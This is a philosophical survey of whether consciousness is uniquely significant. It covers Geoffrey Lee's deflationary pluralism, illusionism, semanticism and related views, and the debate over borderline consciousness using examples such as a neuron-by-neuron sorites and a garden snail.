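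Third, we expect natural properties to be the ones that causally explain why things happen. But large-scale causal patterns surely depend on the basic physical facts. If naturalness doesn't depend on those facts, then either it isn't tied to causal explanation or the causal patterns are a further basic feature of the world.

Fourth, a basic feature of the world would presumably be precise, but Lee doubts that there is an exact fact about how labradors compare with rhododendrons.

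None of these worries is a refutation, and the fourth will persuade only people who think that vagueness can't be in the world itself. The second seems the most serious. A top-down judge can answer that we know how natural consciousness is because we have it, but she must then explain how having it could make us aware of a fact that isn't contained in, or settled by, its physical nature.

Lee suggests that the naturalness of a high-level property consists in its causal-explanatory significance, which is roughly how much it helps to explain why things happen. Being a labrador explains a good deal about how an animal looks, eats and behaves, while being a banatron explains almost nothing. He thinks the observer could judge this from the physical facts. Chalmers and Frank Jackson have argued that anyone who knew all the basic facts could in principle deduce every other fact by reasoning alone.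 Lee needs only the weaker claim that studying a property from the outside is the best way to find out how much it explains.

He acknowledges that nobody knows how to define naturalness in terms of explanation. A property may also be explanatory only relative to something we want explained. A dog's breed, for example, helps to explain its coat but not its position on the sofa. If no target is objectively more worth explaining than any other, there may be no overall ranking of properties, and high-level nihilism would follow. This wouldn't support the ordinary view, however, because if no high-level property is more natural than any other, consciousness isn't the most natural of them.

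More damagingly, Lee admits in a footnote that causal-explanatory significance isn't what he had in mind when he thought of consciousness as deep. Consciousness might have seemed just as significant to him if it had no effects. So it isn't clear that common sense ever claimed what his argument denies. He replies that causal-explanatory significance may be the only respectable kind of naturalness a complex physical property can have. If so, people who think consciousness is outstandingly natural will have to defend that view on this ground, even if they would have preferred another.

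### Generality and detail

We can now ask whether consciousness explains much more than its rivals do. Like many philosophers of psychology, Lee assumes that psychologists explain what we do by describing how we function, and that they can do so at many levels.

We can explain why a car stopped by saying that the driver pressed the brake pedal, and this explanation works for almost any car. We can also describe the fluid in the brake lines and the pads gripping the discs. That description doesn't apply to cars with other kinds of brakes, but it explains more about this one, including why it takes longer to stop when the fluid leaks. Descriptions of the mind involve the same tradeoff. A very abstract description covers humans, dogs and perhaps some aliens, and shows the broad plan of the system. As we add detail, we cover fewer creatures and learn more about how each of them works.

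Lee doubts that there is any fact about how much detail is worth giving up for more generality. Even if there were, he sees no reason to expect it to strongly favour the one level at which we could say what consciousness is. This is his main reason for thinking that consciousness doesn't stand out from the other properties humans have.

His argument about alien rivals is simpler. The internal states of his aliens do much of what conscious states do in us, so these consciousness-like states would presumably be about as useful in explaining why an alien reached for a cup as our conscious states are in explaining why a person does.

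The argument about levels is suggestive but less convincing than the argument about alien rivals, because some properties are clearly more useful than similar ones that are more general or more detailed. Chemists can predict a great deal from an element's atomic number, the number of protons in each of its atoms. They would predict much less from a vaguer category such as "fairly heavy atom", and for most purposes they would gain little by adding the position of every electron. One level can be clearly best in a particular case even if there is no general way to weigh generality against detail. Whether consciousness is like atomic number depends partly on the brain, and an abrupt change in brain activity at the onset of experience would be some evidence that it is. Lee acknowledges that a satisfactory answer would need a full account of what happens in the brain when people have experiences,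 and he describes his own remarks on the subject as embarrassingly brief.

### Can an unconscious being have good reasons?

So far we have considered what causes a body to move. But when we explain why a woman crossed the road, we usually mention what she believed and wanted. Perhaps she saw a friend on the other side. If only conscious beings do things for reasons, consciousness might have a unique role in explaining action after all.

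On one view, such explanations are just causal explanations in a convenient form. When we say the woman believed her friend was across the road, we describe a state of her brain by what it tends to make her do. Lee thinks consciousness would have no special role on this view. Scientists already describe unconscious parts of the brain as representing edges, distances and so on, and use these descriptions to explain what the brain does next.

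But we may also mean that it was reasonable for the woman to cross. This second kind of explanation justifies her action as well as giving its cause. We don't normally explain the hidden workings of the brain this way. When the part of the visual system that detects edges makes a mistake, nobody thinks it has been hasty or prejudiced. This may be because only conscious beings can be reasonable or unreasonable.

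Declan Smithies defends a sweeping version of this in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). He argues that all justification for beliefs ultimately depends on consciousness, so only conscious creatures have justification to know anything about the world. If Smithies is right, the aliens without neurons may collect information and act on it very effectively, but they never have a good reason to believe there is a cup on the table. Lee was responding to an earlier manuscript by Smithies.

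The real condition of blindsight makes this more tempting. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in one region of their visual field, but when a researcher makes them guess what is there, they guess surprisingly well. We may feel that such a patient has no justification for believing there is a cross on her left, at least until she learns how good her guesses are. She seems to be missing a conscious experience of the cross.

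Lee replies that an unconscious alien could be as justified in its perceptual beliefs as we are. Its beliefs could be just as reliable. Many philosophers think that a justified belief must also fit properly with the believer's other mental states. The alien could meet this condition too, because its states are related to each other in many of the ways that ours are. To deny that its beliefs are justified, we would have to insist that consciousness itself is essential to justification.

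He also suspects that people are generalizing from the human case. If you had no conscious experience of a blue cup, you probably wouldn't be justified in believing that one was in front of you. But this may be true of all humans and not of all possible believers. Blindsight is a limited example for the same reason, since the patients have to be prompted to guess and don't rely on the information as they do on ordinary sight, whereas the aliens use their perceptual states for everything that we use ours for. Berger, in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, goes further than Lee and rejects the claim even for ordinary perception. He argues that perception can provide evidence about the world without being conscious, and that being conscious isn't enough for it to do so.

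Lee has another reply, which is weaker in this context. He thinks we normally believe that consciousness justifies beliefs in a special way because we think it is a completely different kind of thing from anything in a zombie. If there is no such deep natural difference, we have less reason to believe in the epistemic one. But the argument from reasons was supposed to show that there is a deep difference, by identifying something that only consciousness could explain, so Lee can't answer it by assuming that there isn't one.

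His later paper *Materialism and the Epistemic Significance of Consciousness* (2014) concentrates on the power of conscious states to justify beliefs. It argues that if materialism is true, an unconscious being could have a family of states with the same power. It also argues that every version of the view that consciousness is unique in this respect either is incompatible with reductive materialism or has some other serious problem. This makes it clearer that his position is conditional. Someone who is more certain that the alien has no reasons than that reductive materialism is true can reject reductive materialism instead, as Adam Pautz does.

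The dispute also affects one of Chalmers's arguments about the hard problem. Some materialists admit that they can't explain why brain activity comes with experience, but hope to explain in purely physical terms why we find this so puzzling and how we know our own experiences. Chalmers replied in 2006 that a zombie would be physically just like us but lack this knowledge, so materialists can't explain our knowledge unless they first explain why we aren't zombies. He recognized that this assumes the zombie knows less than we do. That assumption needs its own argument if a being without consciousness can be as well placed as we are to know things.

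### Which step could a type-B materialist reject?

Type-B materialists who want to keep the ordinary view of consciousness have to reject one of Lee's steps, and each has its price.

Reductive materialists could say that the physical facts settle all the facts about experience but that consciousness has no definition in physical or functional terms. They would then no longer be reductive materialists, and Lee's argument wouldn't apply to them. But they would have to accept at least one basic connection between the brain and a property they can't define, and many people become reductive materialists to avoid this.

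They might instead claim that introspection does show us what consciousness is, an idea philosophers call revelation. This is hard to reconcile with any kind of materialism on which experience has a hidden physical structure. Roelofs (2020) quotes Philip Goff as saying that revelation is inconsistent with experience being, in itself, quite different from how it appears when we introspect. Type-B materialists believe that it is quite different, so this option isn't really open to them.

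A materialist could instead deny that significance depends on a property's physical nature. For naturalness, this means accepting Schaffer's or Hawthorne's basic facts along with Lee's worries about them. For moral significance, it means holding that pain is terrible and that an almost identical physical state doesn't matter at all, though nothing in their natures explains so large a difference. Johnston seems to have been uncomfortable with such gaps. In later work he considered "personites", which are like people but don't last as long, such as a being that shares all of your life up to next Tuesday and then stops. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, explains that Johnston denied that personites exist because they would have the same moral status as people, which he thought was untenable. Kowalczyk thinks that these arguments fail. But even if they succeed, a materialist can't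 protect the special status of consciousness by denying that similar properties exist, because any complex physical property plainly has others very like it.

They could also reject the fifth step and bet that consciousness will turn out to be more like atomic number than like the category of planets. Materialists can reasonably make this bet, but it makes the depth of consciousness depend on future discoveries about the brain, which is not how most people think of it. Even if the bet succeeded, it would show only that consciousness is locally outstanding, not that it stands out from anything an alien might have.

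A type-B materialist can most naturally resist the fourth step. Type-B materialists already think that someone could know every physical fact about a creature and be unable to work out whether it was conscious, even though the physical facts settle the matter. They could likewise say that the significance of pain depends entirely on its physical nature, but that we have to feel pain to appreciate that significance, so Lee's unfeeling scientist would miss it. Lee considers this possibility for naturalness and thinks it fails if naturalness is just a matter of how much a property explains. He doesn't rule it out for moral significance. Pautz isn't a reductive materialist, but a type-B materialist could agree with his claim in *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance* that we simply know that pain by its nature gives us a reason to want it to stop.

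This seems to be the best defence, but it doesn't fully establish the ordinary view. To know that consciousness is uniquely significant, we would have to know how it compares with its rivals. A woman may learn how bad pain is by feeling it, but this doesn't teach her anything about the state that plays a similar role in an alien. Neither has been in the other's state, so neither can compare the two in this way.

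## How does it differ from denying that consciousness exists?

Like most philosophers, Geoffrey Lee takes it as obvious that people have experiences, so he doesn't reject the deep line between conscious beings and the rest by denying that conscious beings exist. But it is easy to mistake deflationary pluralism for one of several other views that also conflict with the idea of a deep line.

Suppose a red lobster and a blue lobster have almost the same nervous system, and we call the red one conscious and the blue one not. On the ordinary view, if we are right, there is an enormous difference between them. A pluralist can agree that only the red lobster is conscious, but thinks the blue one may be quasi-conscious.

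### Illusionism

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects with the mind alone. If somebody seemed to have this power, we could accept it and revise physics, accept it and try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or decide that it was a trick and find out how the trick worked. Dualists would revise science to include consciousness, while most materialists try to explain it with the science we have. Illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and they try to explain why it seems to.

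When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her visual system goes into a complicated state that carries information about the tomato, stirs up memories and perhaps makes her hungry. Illusionists accept all this, and they usually accept that she can notice the state by introspection. But they say she gets only a partial and distorted view of it, in which its complexity appears as one simple feel, the redness of red. According to Frankish, nothing in her has that feel. She has only what he calls a quasi-phenomenal property, a physical property that people mistake for a feel when they introspect.

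Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this kind of view, compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. The icons let someone drag a file into a folder without understanding the machine, though nothing inside it looks like a file or a folder. Dennett thought our view of our own minds is useful and misleading in much the same way, except that there is no screen in the head and nobody watching it.

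Illusionism is milder than some other views called eliminativism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that eliminativists like the Churchlands deny that the relevant mental states exist at all, whereas Frankish accepts that we have experiences and denies only that they have the special quality philosophers call phenomenal. He would also let people keep talking about how things feel. Similarly, there is nothing wrong with a theatregoer saying that King Lear's anguish was heartbreaking, even though nobody on the stage felt it.

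If a zombie is simply a being without phenomenal consciousness, then on this view we are all zombies. Frankish admits this, but he rejects the usual description of zombies as dark inside. He thinks having an inner life consists in being aware of one's own states in the way that produces the illusion, and a zombie that worked exactly like us would have that awareness too.

So neither lobster is phenomenally conscious, and neither is the cook. The lobsters may still differ in how they keep track of their own states, and perhaps only the red one does this in a way that could produce the illusion. Illusionists can disagree about how much that would matter. One might even draw a deep line around the beings that have the illusion, so an illusionist need not be a pluralist. But François Kammerer has argued that illusionists should also reconsider the moral importance of consciousness.

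### Can we doubt that we have experiences?

The main objection to illusionism is that the existence of experience is beyond doubt. A man with toothache may be wrong about which tooth is decaying, but it seems that he can't be wrong that it hurts. Chalmers argues that consciousness is itself one of the data. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe, whereas our reason for believing in pain isn't that it explains something else. Pain is one of the things a theory of the mind has to explain, so a theory that denies pain exists seems to fail from the start.

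Frankish replies that our data are people's judgements and reports about their experiences, and that any observation can be mistaken, including an observation of one's own mind. For the man to be unable to be wrong about his toothache, he would need access to it that didn't depend on any causal process, since causal processes can go wrong. Chalmers thinks we do have such access, which he calls acquaintance. Frankish objects that acquaintance would make no difference to what anyone thinks or says. The man's brain has to represent his toothache before he can think about it or mention it to his dentist, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance wouldn't make his thoughts about it certain.

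John Searle's version of the objection is that a stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if it seems to someone exactly as if she is having conscious experiences, then she is having them. Frankish thinks this depends on what "seems" means. If it means having an experience with a certain feel, the objection assumes what illusionists deny. If it means representing oneself as having such an experience, a being could do that without having one, and illusionists claim that we do.

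Frankish also gives a reason to distrust the conviction that we have these feels. Even many opponents of materialism agree that a zombie would insist that it was conscious as confidently as we do, and that physical causes would fully explain why. If we would make the same claims whether or not we had any non-physical feels, those claims are no evidence that we have any. This argument works only against people who think consciousness is non-physical, since a materialist can say that pain is one of the physical causes of our talk about pain. To materialists, he argues that when something resists physical explanation and only shows up from one point of view, as consciousness seems to, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion.

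In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to commentators, Frankish accepts that the intuition against his view is powerful. But he thinks that while we know so little about the brain, it is rational not to trust that intuition and to see how far illusionist research can go. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, and his replies show that illusionism is not simply self-contradictory. But a person in severe pain is likely to be more certain that it hurts than that all of Frankish's premises are true.

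Deflationary pluralists avoid the objection because they can say that the man's tooth hurts and that he knows it does. They only deny that his pain is far more significant than every similar state, and he can't establish that by attending to his tooth.

But pluralists have a burden that illusionists don't. They have to compare phenomenal pain with a similar state that lacks experience, and convince us that the second state could be just as significant. Illusionists avoid this comparison because they think that nothing has phenomenal pain. The comparison requires some way of measuring significance, and we have already seen how hard it is to measure even the naturalness of a complex property.

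A materialist pluralist must also explain how consciousness can be both real and physical. Frankish thinks that anyone who tries will end up as an illusionist. Most materialists already say that experience only seems to have some of its features, such as being completely private or impossible to describe. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, and asks what remains of a feel without these features, apart from a physical property that we mistake for one. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, and that no middle position is tenable. He accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism.

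Frankish allows that materialists can believe in physical feels if they are content never to explain how brain activity amounts to them. Lee generally assumes that there is such an explanatory gap, so he can take this option, although people who became materialists in order to explain consciousness may not like it. But much of his argument would still hold even if there were no feels. Being in states that we mistake for feels is presumably also a complex physical property, and an illusionist can ask whether it is any more significant than the properties most like it.

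### When the question has no answer

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, also concludes that consciousness does not exist, but he argues from how we use the word. People usually define consciousness with vague phrases such as "what it is like to be" something. Yet when they ask whether a computer program is conscious, they assume that there is an exact answer that could be discovered. On his definition, a property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort almost everything by whether, and to what extent, it has the property. He concludes that consciousness does not meet this definition because nobody could sort all beings using such vague phrases.

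Anthis illustrates this with a sheet of paper covered in circles, triangles and squiggles. He points to one shape and calls it a "baltad", a word he has made up. If he has no further definition in mind, nobody can find out which of the other shapes are baltads, however carefully they study them, even though the shape he pointed to certainly is one. In his view, each of us can likewise point inwardly to something and call it consciousness, but this doesn't determine which other beings have it. Galen Strawson has called eliminativism "the silliest claim ever made". Anthis replies that Strawson is attacking people who deny that we can point to anything at all in this way, and says he hasn't seen anyone explicitly deny it.

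On this view, what the two lobsters' nervous systems do is a scientific question, and which of these capacities to count as consciousness is a decision about a word. If we call only the red lobster conscious, we haven't discovered anything more about it. Pluralism is similar, but Lee can accept that there is a correct answer about the blue lobster. He thinks the answer may tell us nothing important, whereas Anthis thinks there is no answer until someone defines consciousness more exactly.

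Much depends on what Anthis means by "exist". He accepts that by his standard wetness and brightness don't exist either, except as loose clusters of cases. He suggests that readers who dislike this standard can read him as asking whether consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be. A materialist might still answer that it isn't. Before modern chemistry, people could only explain what water was by pointing to rivers and rain, but those samples had a common nature that already distinguished water from other clear liquids. If our examples of conscious experience also have a common nature, the word "consciousness" may have a more definite meaning than anyone can yet state.

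Anthis considers a similar case in a footnote. Suppose that whenever scientists switched off a certain brain circuit, people said that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. Suppose also that AI systems reported experiences only when they had this circuit. He admits that the vagueness would then hardly matter in practice, but he thinks such a discovery is extremely unlikely.

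Some philosophers leave more to how people come to use the word "consciousness". According to *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), when we consider a very unfamiliar being, we should ask whether we could arrange to meet it and how our talk about consciousness would adapt if we did, rather than whether it has some hidden essence of consciousness. This may never lead to agreement. The paper also cites Hilary Putnam, who held in 1964 that the claim that language-using robots are conscious is neither true nor false until we make a decision about it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* raises the possibility of replacing "consciousness" with more precise words, since the term can refer to many distinctions at once. Anthis would keep the word for now because no other could yet serve the same purpose.

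### Fuzziness, animals and machines

These questions also come up outside academic philosophy. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) asks which beings deserve moral concern. He wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that needed to decide, among other things, how much to value work on the welfare of chickens and fish. He stresses that he isn't a specialist, and he assumes without detailed argument that consciousness is physical and that anything that processes information in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. He also calls himself an illusionist and thinks that the boundary of consciousness is extremely fuzzy, like the boundary of life and unlike that of water.

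He doubts that there is a clear line between conscious and unconscious processes in one person, any more than between conscious and unconscious animals. As a teenager, he sometimes twisted an ankle while playing basketball and felt no pain until the play ended. He thinks that whatever his nervous system was doing in the meantime was probably not conscious, but that some part of his brain might have had an experience before he became aware of it.

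Muehlhauser's illusionism seems milder than Frankish's. He says that consciousness is real, that there is something it is like to be us and probably nothing it is like to be a chess-playing computer, and that this difference matters morally. He thinks the illusion is that experiences have an intrinsic quality that no account of how the brain works could capture. But he defines consciousness mainly by example, such as vivid emotions and dreams, and Frankish would agree that it exists in that sense, so their disagreement may be partly verbal.

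Muehlhauser concludes that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not conscious and that insects probably aren't, though he warns that his probabilities are "made-up". It isn't clear what they are probabilities of. He quotes Dennett, who thought that asking whether all mammals are probably conscious was beginning to look like asking whether any birds are wise or any reptiles have gumption. Anthis would call such estimates incoherent, but they make more sense as guesses about which animals Muehlhauser would count as conscious if he knew much more about how their brains work. He expects scientists eventually to break consciousness down into many separate capacities. We could then ask which of these we care about and stop arguing over where to draw the line.

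He would presumably see little point in arguing over which side of the line the blue lobster is on. But one can believe in a fuzzy boundary without being a pluralist. No exact moment separates day from night, yet noon and midnight are very different. Someone could think that clear cases of consciousness differ just as much from everything else.

Some people who write online about AI welfare defend a stronger illusionism. They argue that materialists who believe in deep facts about who is really in pain can't explain what those facts would be, because whatever physical process the materialists suggest, it still seems possible to ask whether the pain is there. If there are no such facts, understanding consciousness is more like understanding life, and scientists who knew exactly how a machine worked would have no hidden fact left to discover about whether it was suffering. A pluralist can agree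 that these scientists might have nothing important left to learn without concluding that anyone's pain is unreal.

### Attitudes, arbitrary groupings and jade

Some philosophers think that a person who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing disapproval rather than stating a fact. An expressivist about consciousness would say something similar about "the red lobster is conscious". The speaker might, for example, be expressing concern for the red lobster that she withholds from the blue one. An expressivist could criticize her for treating two such similar animals so differently, but not for getting a fact about consciousness wrong. Lee finds this implausible. We think conscious beings matter, but we don't think that calling something conscious is the same as saying that it matters. A torturer can be quite sure that his victim is conscious without feeling any concern.

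*From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* starts from a method of processing information that would leave an agent puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world. It arrives at a view of phenomenal facts that is in a sense illusionist and partly resembles what expressivists say about morality.

Nihilists about naturalness think no grouping is objectively better than any other. They accept that consciousness exists but deny that there is a deep line around it, as they would for life or gold. This makes the lobsters harder to compare. A pluralist thinks the blue lobster's state may be about as significant as the red one's because the two are objectively very alike. A thorough nihilist thinks the two lobsters are no more alike than the red lobster and a teapot, except relative to our interests.

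The disjunctive view is easier to confuse with pluralism. Jewellers use the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. On the disjunctive view, "conscious" likewise covers several kinds of state with nothing deep in common, perhaps one in humans and a very different one in an android. Ned Block takes this possibility seriously. The red lobster could then be conscious and still have much more in common with the blue lobster than with a conscious android. Lee thinks this comes uncomfortably close to denying that consciousness exists, since someone who discovered that jade was two minerals could just as reasonably say there is no such thing as jade. His own view allows consciousness to be a single natural kind, though the wider group of quasi-conscious beings may have little in common.

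| View | Does consciousness exist? | Can "is it conscious?" be an empty question? | Is there a deep line around conscious beings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary pluralism | Yes | Yes, in problem cases | No, because similar properties are about as significant |
| Frankish's illusionism | Not phenomenal consciousness | For phenomenal consciousness, the answer is always no | No, though there could be one around beings that have the illusion |
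| Anthis's semanticism | Not as an exact property | It has no answer until someone sharpens the definition | No |
| Muehlhauser's view | Yes | Yes, near the boundary | No clear line, but the difference matters morally |
| Expressivism | There is no such fact to state | It asks for an attitude, not a fact | Only in our attitudes |
| Nihilism about naturalness | Yes | Yes, always | No, and there is none around anything else |
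| Disjunctive view | Yes, as several unlike states | Yes | No, because conscious beings have nothing deep in common |

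## Can it be indeterminate whether a being is conscious?

An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. Suppose a surgeon removes a woman's neurons one at a time, while machines keep the rest of her brain alive. At the start she is wide awake and can smell the disinfectant. At the end she has no neurons left. Three claims about this operation seem true:

1. With all her neurons in place, the woman is conscious.
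2. With no neurons left, she isn't conscious.
3. Removing a single neuron never makes the difference between being conscious and not being conscious.

They can't all be true. If she is conscious with all her neurons, the third claim implies that she is conscious with one fewer, and therefore with two fewer, and so on. After about 86 billion steps, it implies that she is conscious with no neurons, which the second claim denies. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has taken away every grain.

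If we give up the third claim, we can say either that there is one neuron whose removal ends her experience, or that somewhere in the middle of the operation she becomes a borderline case, neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. If we give up the second claim, it is hard to avoid saying that everything is conscious. And if we give up the first, nothing is conscious, because nothing is a better candidate than a woman who is wide awake. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2023) sets out the same four options for the range of things from electrons to people. It argues that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes should accept borderline cases.

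Supervaluationism, a well-known theory of vagueness, shows how borderline cases could make the third claim false, even though it still sounds true. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it exact, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Every sharpening of "conscious" puts the cut-off at some neuron, so it is true that some neuron makes the difference, and the third claim is false. But different sharpenings put the cut-off at different neurons, so we can't truly say of any particular neuron that it makes the difference. Supervaluationists accept the same strange result for heaps and bald heads.

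### What each way out costs

If nothing is conscious, then the woman had no experiences even before the operation. We have already seen why most people can't believe this. Schwitzgebel adds that denying consciousness may not solve the puzzle. People who reject phenomenal consciousness will presumably still want a word for some psychological property that she has and a stone lacks, and they will then have to say whether that property has an exact boundary.

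Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is everywhere, even in elementary particles. It is hard to believe that a single electron feels anything, and panpsychists also have to say which combinations of particles are conscious. If every combination is, however scattered, then Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in your body belongs to about 10^(10^79) conscious beings. Most panpsychists would rather say that only some combinations are conscious. But then they have to say when the woman's shrinking brain stops being one of those combinations, which is the original puzzle again.

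A sharp cut-off could come in two forms. In the first, the change would be large. The woman is vividly aware of the operating theatre until the surgeon removes one particular neuron, and then she experiences nothing. Sudden large changes, such as water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, bring many other changes with them. The ice can support a coin, and the beam drops its load. We would therefore expect the woman's memory, attention and behaviour to change abruptly at the same neuron.

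Schwitzgebel doubts that the edge of consciousness always comes with a break like this. Waking up is a fairly sudden change in the brain, but people can already be conscious before it, when they dream. He sees no such break in the development of a fetus, or between one animal species and the next. Alternatively, the woman's experience might vanish while everything else about her brain stayed almost the same. Her experience would then seem to have very little to do with what her brain does, or with any evidence we could have that she was conscious.

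He also points out that even water doesn't freeze in an instant. If we look closely enough, we find intermediate states. So anyone who thinks borderline consciousness is impossible, even for a millisecond, has to say that consciousness has a sharper boundary than any ordinary brain process.

The other possibility is that the change at the cut-off is tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because a single penny is very little money but still more than none. The woman's visual field might shrink to a small grey dot, which then disappears. This view doesn't require a dramatic change in the brain, but it is hard to say which creatures would have only the dot. Lizards see quite well, so if they have any visual experience, it is presumably richer than that. The same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for something simple enough to have only the dot, we may end up with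 thermostats, as Chalmers did in 1996.

This argument assumes that a creature with complicated senses must have either complicated experiences or none. Someone could deny this, but they would then have to explain why a lizard that can track a fly experiences only a dot.

### Even the faintest experience is experience

Some philosophers accept one of these drawbacks because borderline consciousness seems to them to make no sense. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, defends the idea that even the faintest consciousness is still consciousness. A patient waking from an anaesthetic may not know where she is or whether she is dreaming, but her confusion is itself an experience. It can also be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but there is a sensation either way. Neither is a borderline case of consciousness, and when we try to imagine one, we seem to imagine either a faint experience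 or no experience at all.

Michael Antony turned this thought into an argument about concepts, which Schwitzgebel summarizes. Antony claims that to understand a vague word, we must be able to picture a series of cases in which something changes gradually until the word no longer applies. For "bald", we can picture a row of men, each with slightly more hair than the last. For "conscious", it is unclear what we could vary. We can't vary having a point of view, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. We can't vary the number of neurons either, because nothing in the concept of consciousness connects it to neurons. A dualist, a materialist and someone who thinks the whole world is mental can all share the concept. So on Antony's view, the operation on the woman doesn't give us the kind of series we need, because it relies on a theory about what consciousness depends on.

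Simon accepts Antony's conclusion but not his argument. Our concept of a conscious being may require fairly complex functioning, even if we can also conceive of equally complex zombies. If so, we could picture a series of creatures of decreasing complexity, which would meet Antony's requirement. Schwitzgebel objects that even if our concept falls short of Antony's standard, this may only show that we don't fully understand it. Before modern biology, people were wrong about the boundaries of life, and in 1500 they might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead, but they were still talking about living things and gold. Antony allows that science may one day give us a graded concept of consciousness.

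Simon's own argument begins with what he calls the Positive Characterization Thesis. Whenever something is a borderline case of a word, he thinks, some description of it would show a fully competent speaker why it is borderline. If we hear that a man is five foot ten, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall", at least in a room of average European men. Hearing that he is "sort of tall" isn't enough, because it tells us that he is borderline but not why.

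He then uses the claim that zombies are conceivable. Suppose we have a complete physical description of a snail, a fetus or the woman halfway through her operation. If zombies are conceivable, we can't rule out by reasoning alone that everything fitting this description definitely lacks experience. So the description can't show that the case is borderline. Simon argues that descriptions in terms of experience don't help either. Some, such as "half conscious", merely label the case as borderline, and others rely on a different word that raises the same problem. He concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

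Type-B materialists should take this argument seriously, because it doesn't require zombies to be possible. They already admit that zombies are conceivable, so their usual reply to the zombie argument doesn't help them here. If Simon is right, they have to explain how consciousness could have an exact boundary when the physical processes that make it up vary gradually.

Geoffrey Lee notices the same oddity, but he concludes only that if "conscious" is vague, it is a very special example of vagueness, not that it can't be vague. With "bald", we know the word depends on hair, so anyone who can see a man's scalp can tell whether he is a borderline case. With "conscious", we might know every physical fact about a borderline creature, and one person might still be sure it was conscious and another sure it wasn't, without either misunderstanding the word.

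This seems the better conclusion for a type-B materialist. On that view, the physical facts make the woman conscious before her operation, though nobody could work this out from them by reasoning alone. It would be surprising if physical facts could do this for clear cases but not for borderline ones. Simon might answer that vagueness is partly a matter of how competent speakers ought to use a word, so a word can't be vague in a way that no speaker could ever respond to. But he distinguishes vagueness from indeterminacy in general, and allows that there might be no fact about what some words apply to even though they aren't vague. So even if his argument succeeds, it may be indeterminate for some other reason whether a snail is conscious.

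### How a sharp boundary leads to panpsychism

If consciousness has no borderline cases, and an exact cut-off between particles and people seems absurdly arbitrary, one remaining possibility is that there is no cut-off because even particles are conscious. Philip Goff holds this view.

Schwitzgebel describes a version of Goff's argument that combines two ideas. One is that vagueness comes from language, and a word is vague when its users haven't settled on one of several exact meanings. The other is that we know what consciousness is simply by having it and thinking about it. If both are true, we should be able to list possible exact meanings of "conscious" just by thinking, as we can for "bald" (fewer than a thousand hairs, fewer than a thousand and one, and so on), but we can't seem to do so.

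The second idea is a form of revelation, which most materialists reject. Schwitzgebel also doubts that knowing what something is would tell us about its borderline cases. We may know that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons without knowing whether an atom would still count as gold if its protons were held apart.

Schwitzgebel says in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) that Michael Tye had defended the idea that consciousness is vague before his 2021 book, though not in detail. In the book, Tye argues that we face a paradox. If consciousness is a physical property, or depends on one, it must be vague, because physical properties such as having a certain kind of brain state are vague. But it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case.

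Tye's solution is to separate consciousness from what he calls consciousness*, which has no borderline cases and belongs to all matter. A creature is conscious when its matter has the right organization, for example when it forms a brain that shares information widely among its parts. It can be vague whether an animal's brain has the right organization, so Tye can allow that a snail may be a borderline case of consciousness.

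Schwitzgebel objects that Tye adds a new basic property to the whole universe to save an intuition that we would do better to distrust. Tye's proposal may also fail to save that intuition, which was that there must be a definite answer to whether there is something it is like to be a snail. He gives a definite answer about the matter that makes up the snail, but there may still be none about the snail itself. Anyone who found borderline consciousness in snails inconceivable will presumably still find it so.

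### The garden snail

Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine a garden snail at a particular moment. We can imagine it having some simple experience or having none. But we can't imagine a case in between, where there is only sort of something it's like to be the snail. If we try to say how that would feel, we either say it wouldn't feel like anything or start listing experiences the snail might have.

He admits that this intuition is powerful, but he thinks it comes from asking for something impossible. We try to imagine what it would definitely be like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. In the same way, someone might refuse to believe in shades between green and blue until we showed him one that exactly matched a sample of pure green. Any shade that matched would be green, not in between. So if borderline consciousness exists, we should expect to be unable to imagine it.

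Schwitzgebel also distinguishes two senses of "inconceivable". A four-sided triangle is inconceivable because the description contradicts itself. A schoolchild who first hears about imaginary numbers may find them inconceivable in a different sense, because nobody could count 3i sheep. But the mathematics contains no contradiction, and physicists use it all the time. He thinks borderline consciousness is inconceivable only in the way imaginary numbers are.

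Geoffrey Lee makes a similar point about unconsciousness. We can't imagine from the inside what it is like to be unconscious either, because it isn't like anything, but nobody concludes that being unconscious is impossible. Both failures probably reflect the limits of this kind of imagination more than the nature of consciousness.

This reply deals well with the light metaphor and with the feeling that half an experience must already be an experience. But it gives no independent reason to believe in borderline cases. That reason has to come from the fact that brains vary gradually and from the problems with the other options. The reply also works less well against Simon, who asks for a description that would show why a case is borderline, not for a way to imagine it from the inside.

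Schwitzgebel partly answers that request. Suppose we discovered that a creature is definitely conscious when its workspace, the system that shares information around its brain, has some size X, and definitely not conscious at size X minus 1,000, with no sudden change in between. We could then study creatures with workspaces of size X minus 360, and after a while the idea of an in-between state might stop seeming strange. We might even invent an everyday word for such states, and he suggests "mizzy". We don't currently have the theory or much practical need for the word.

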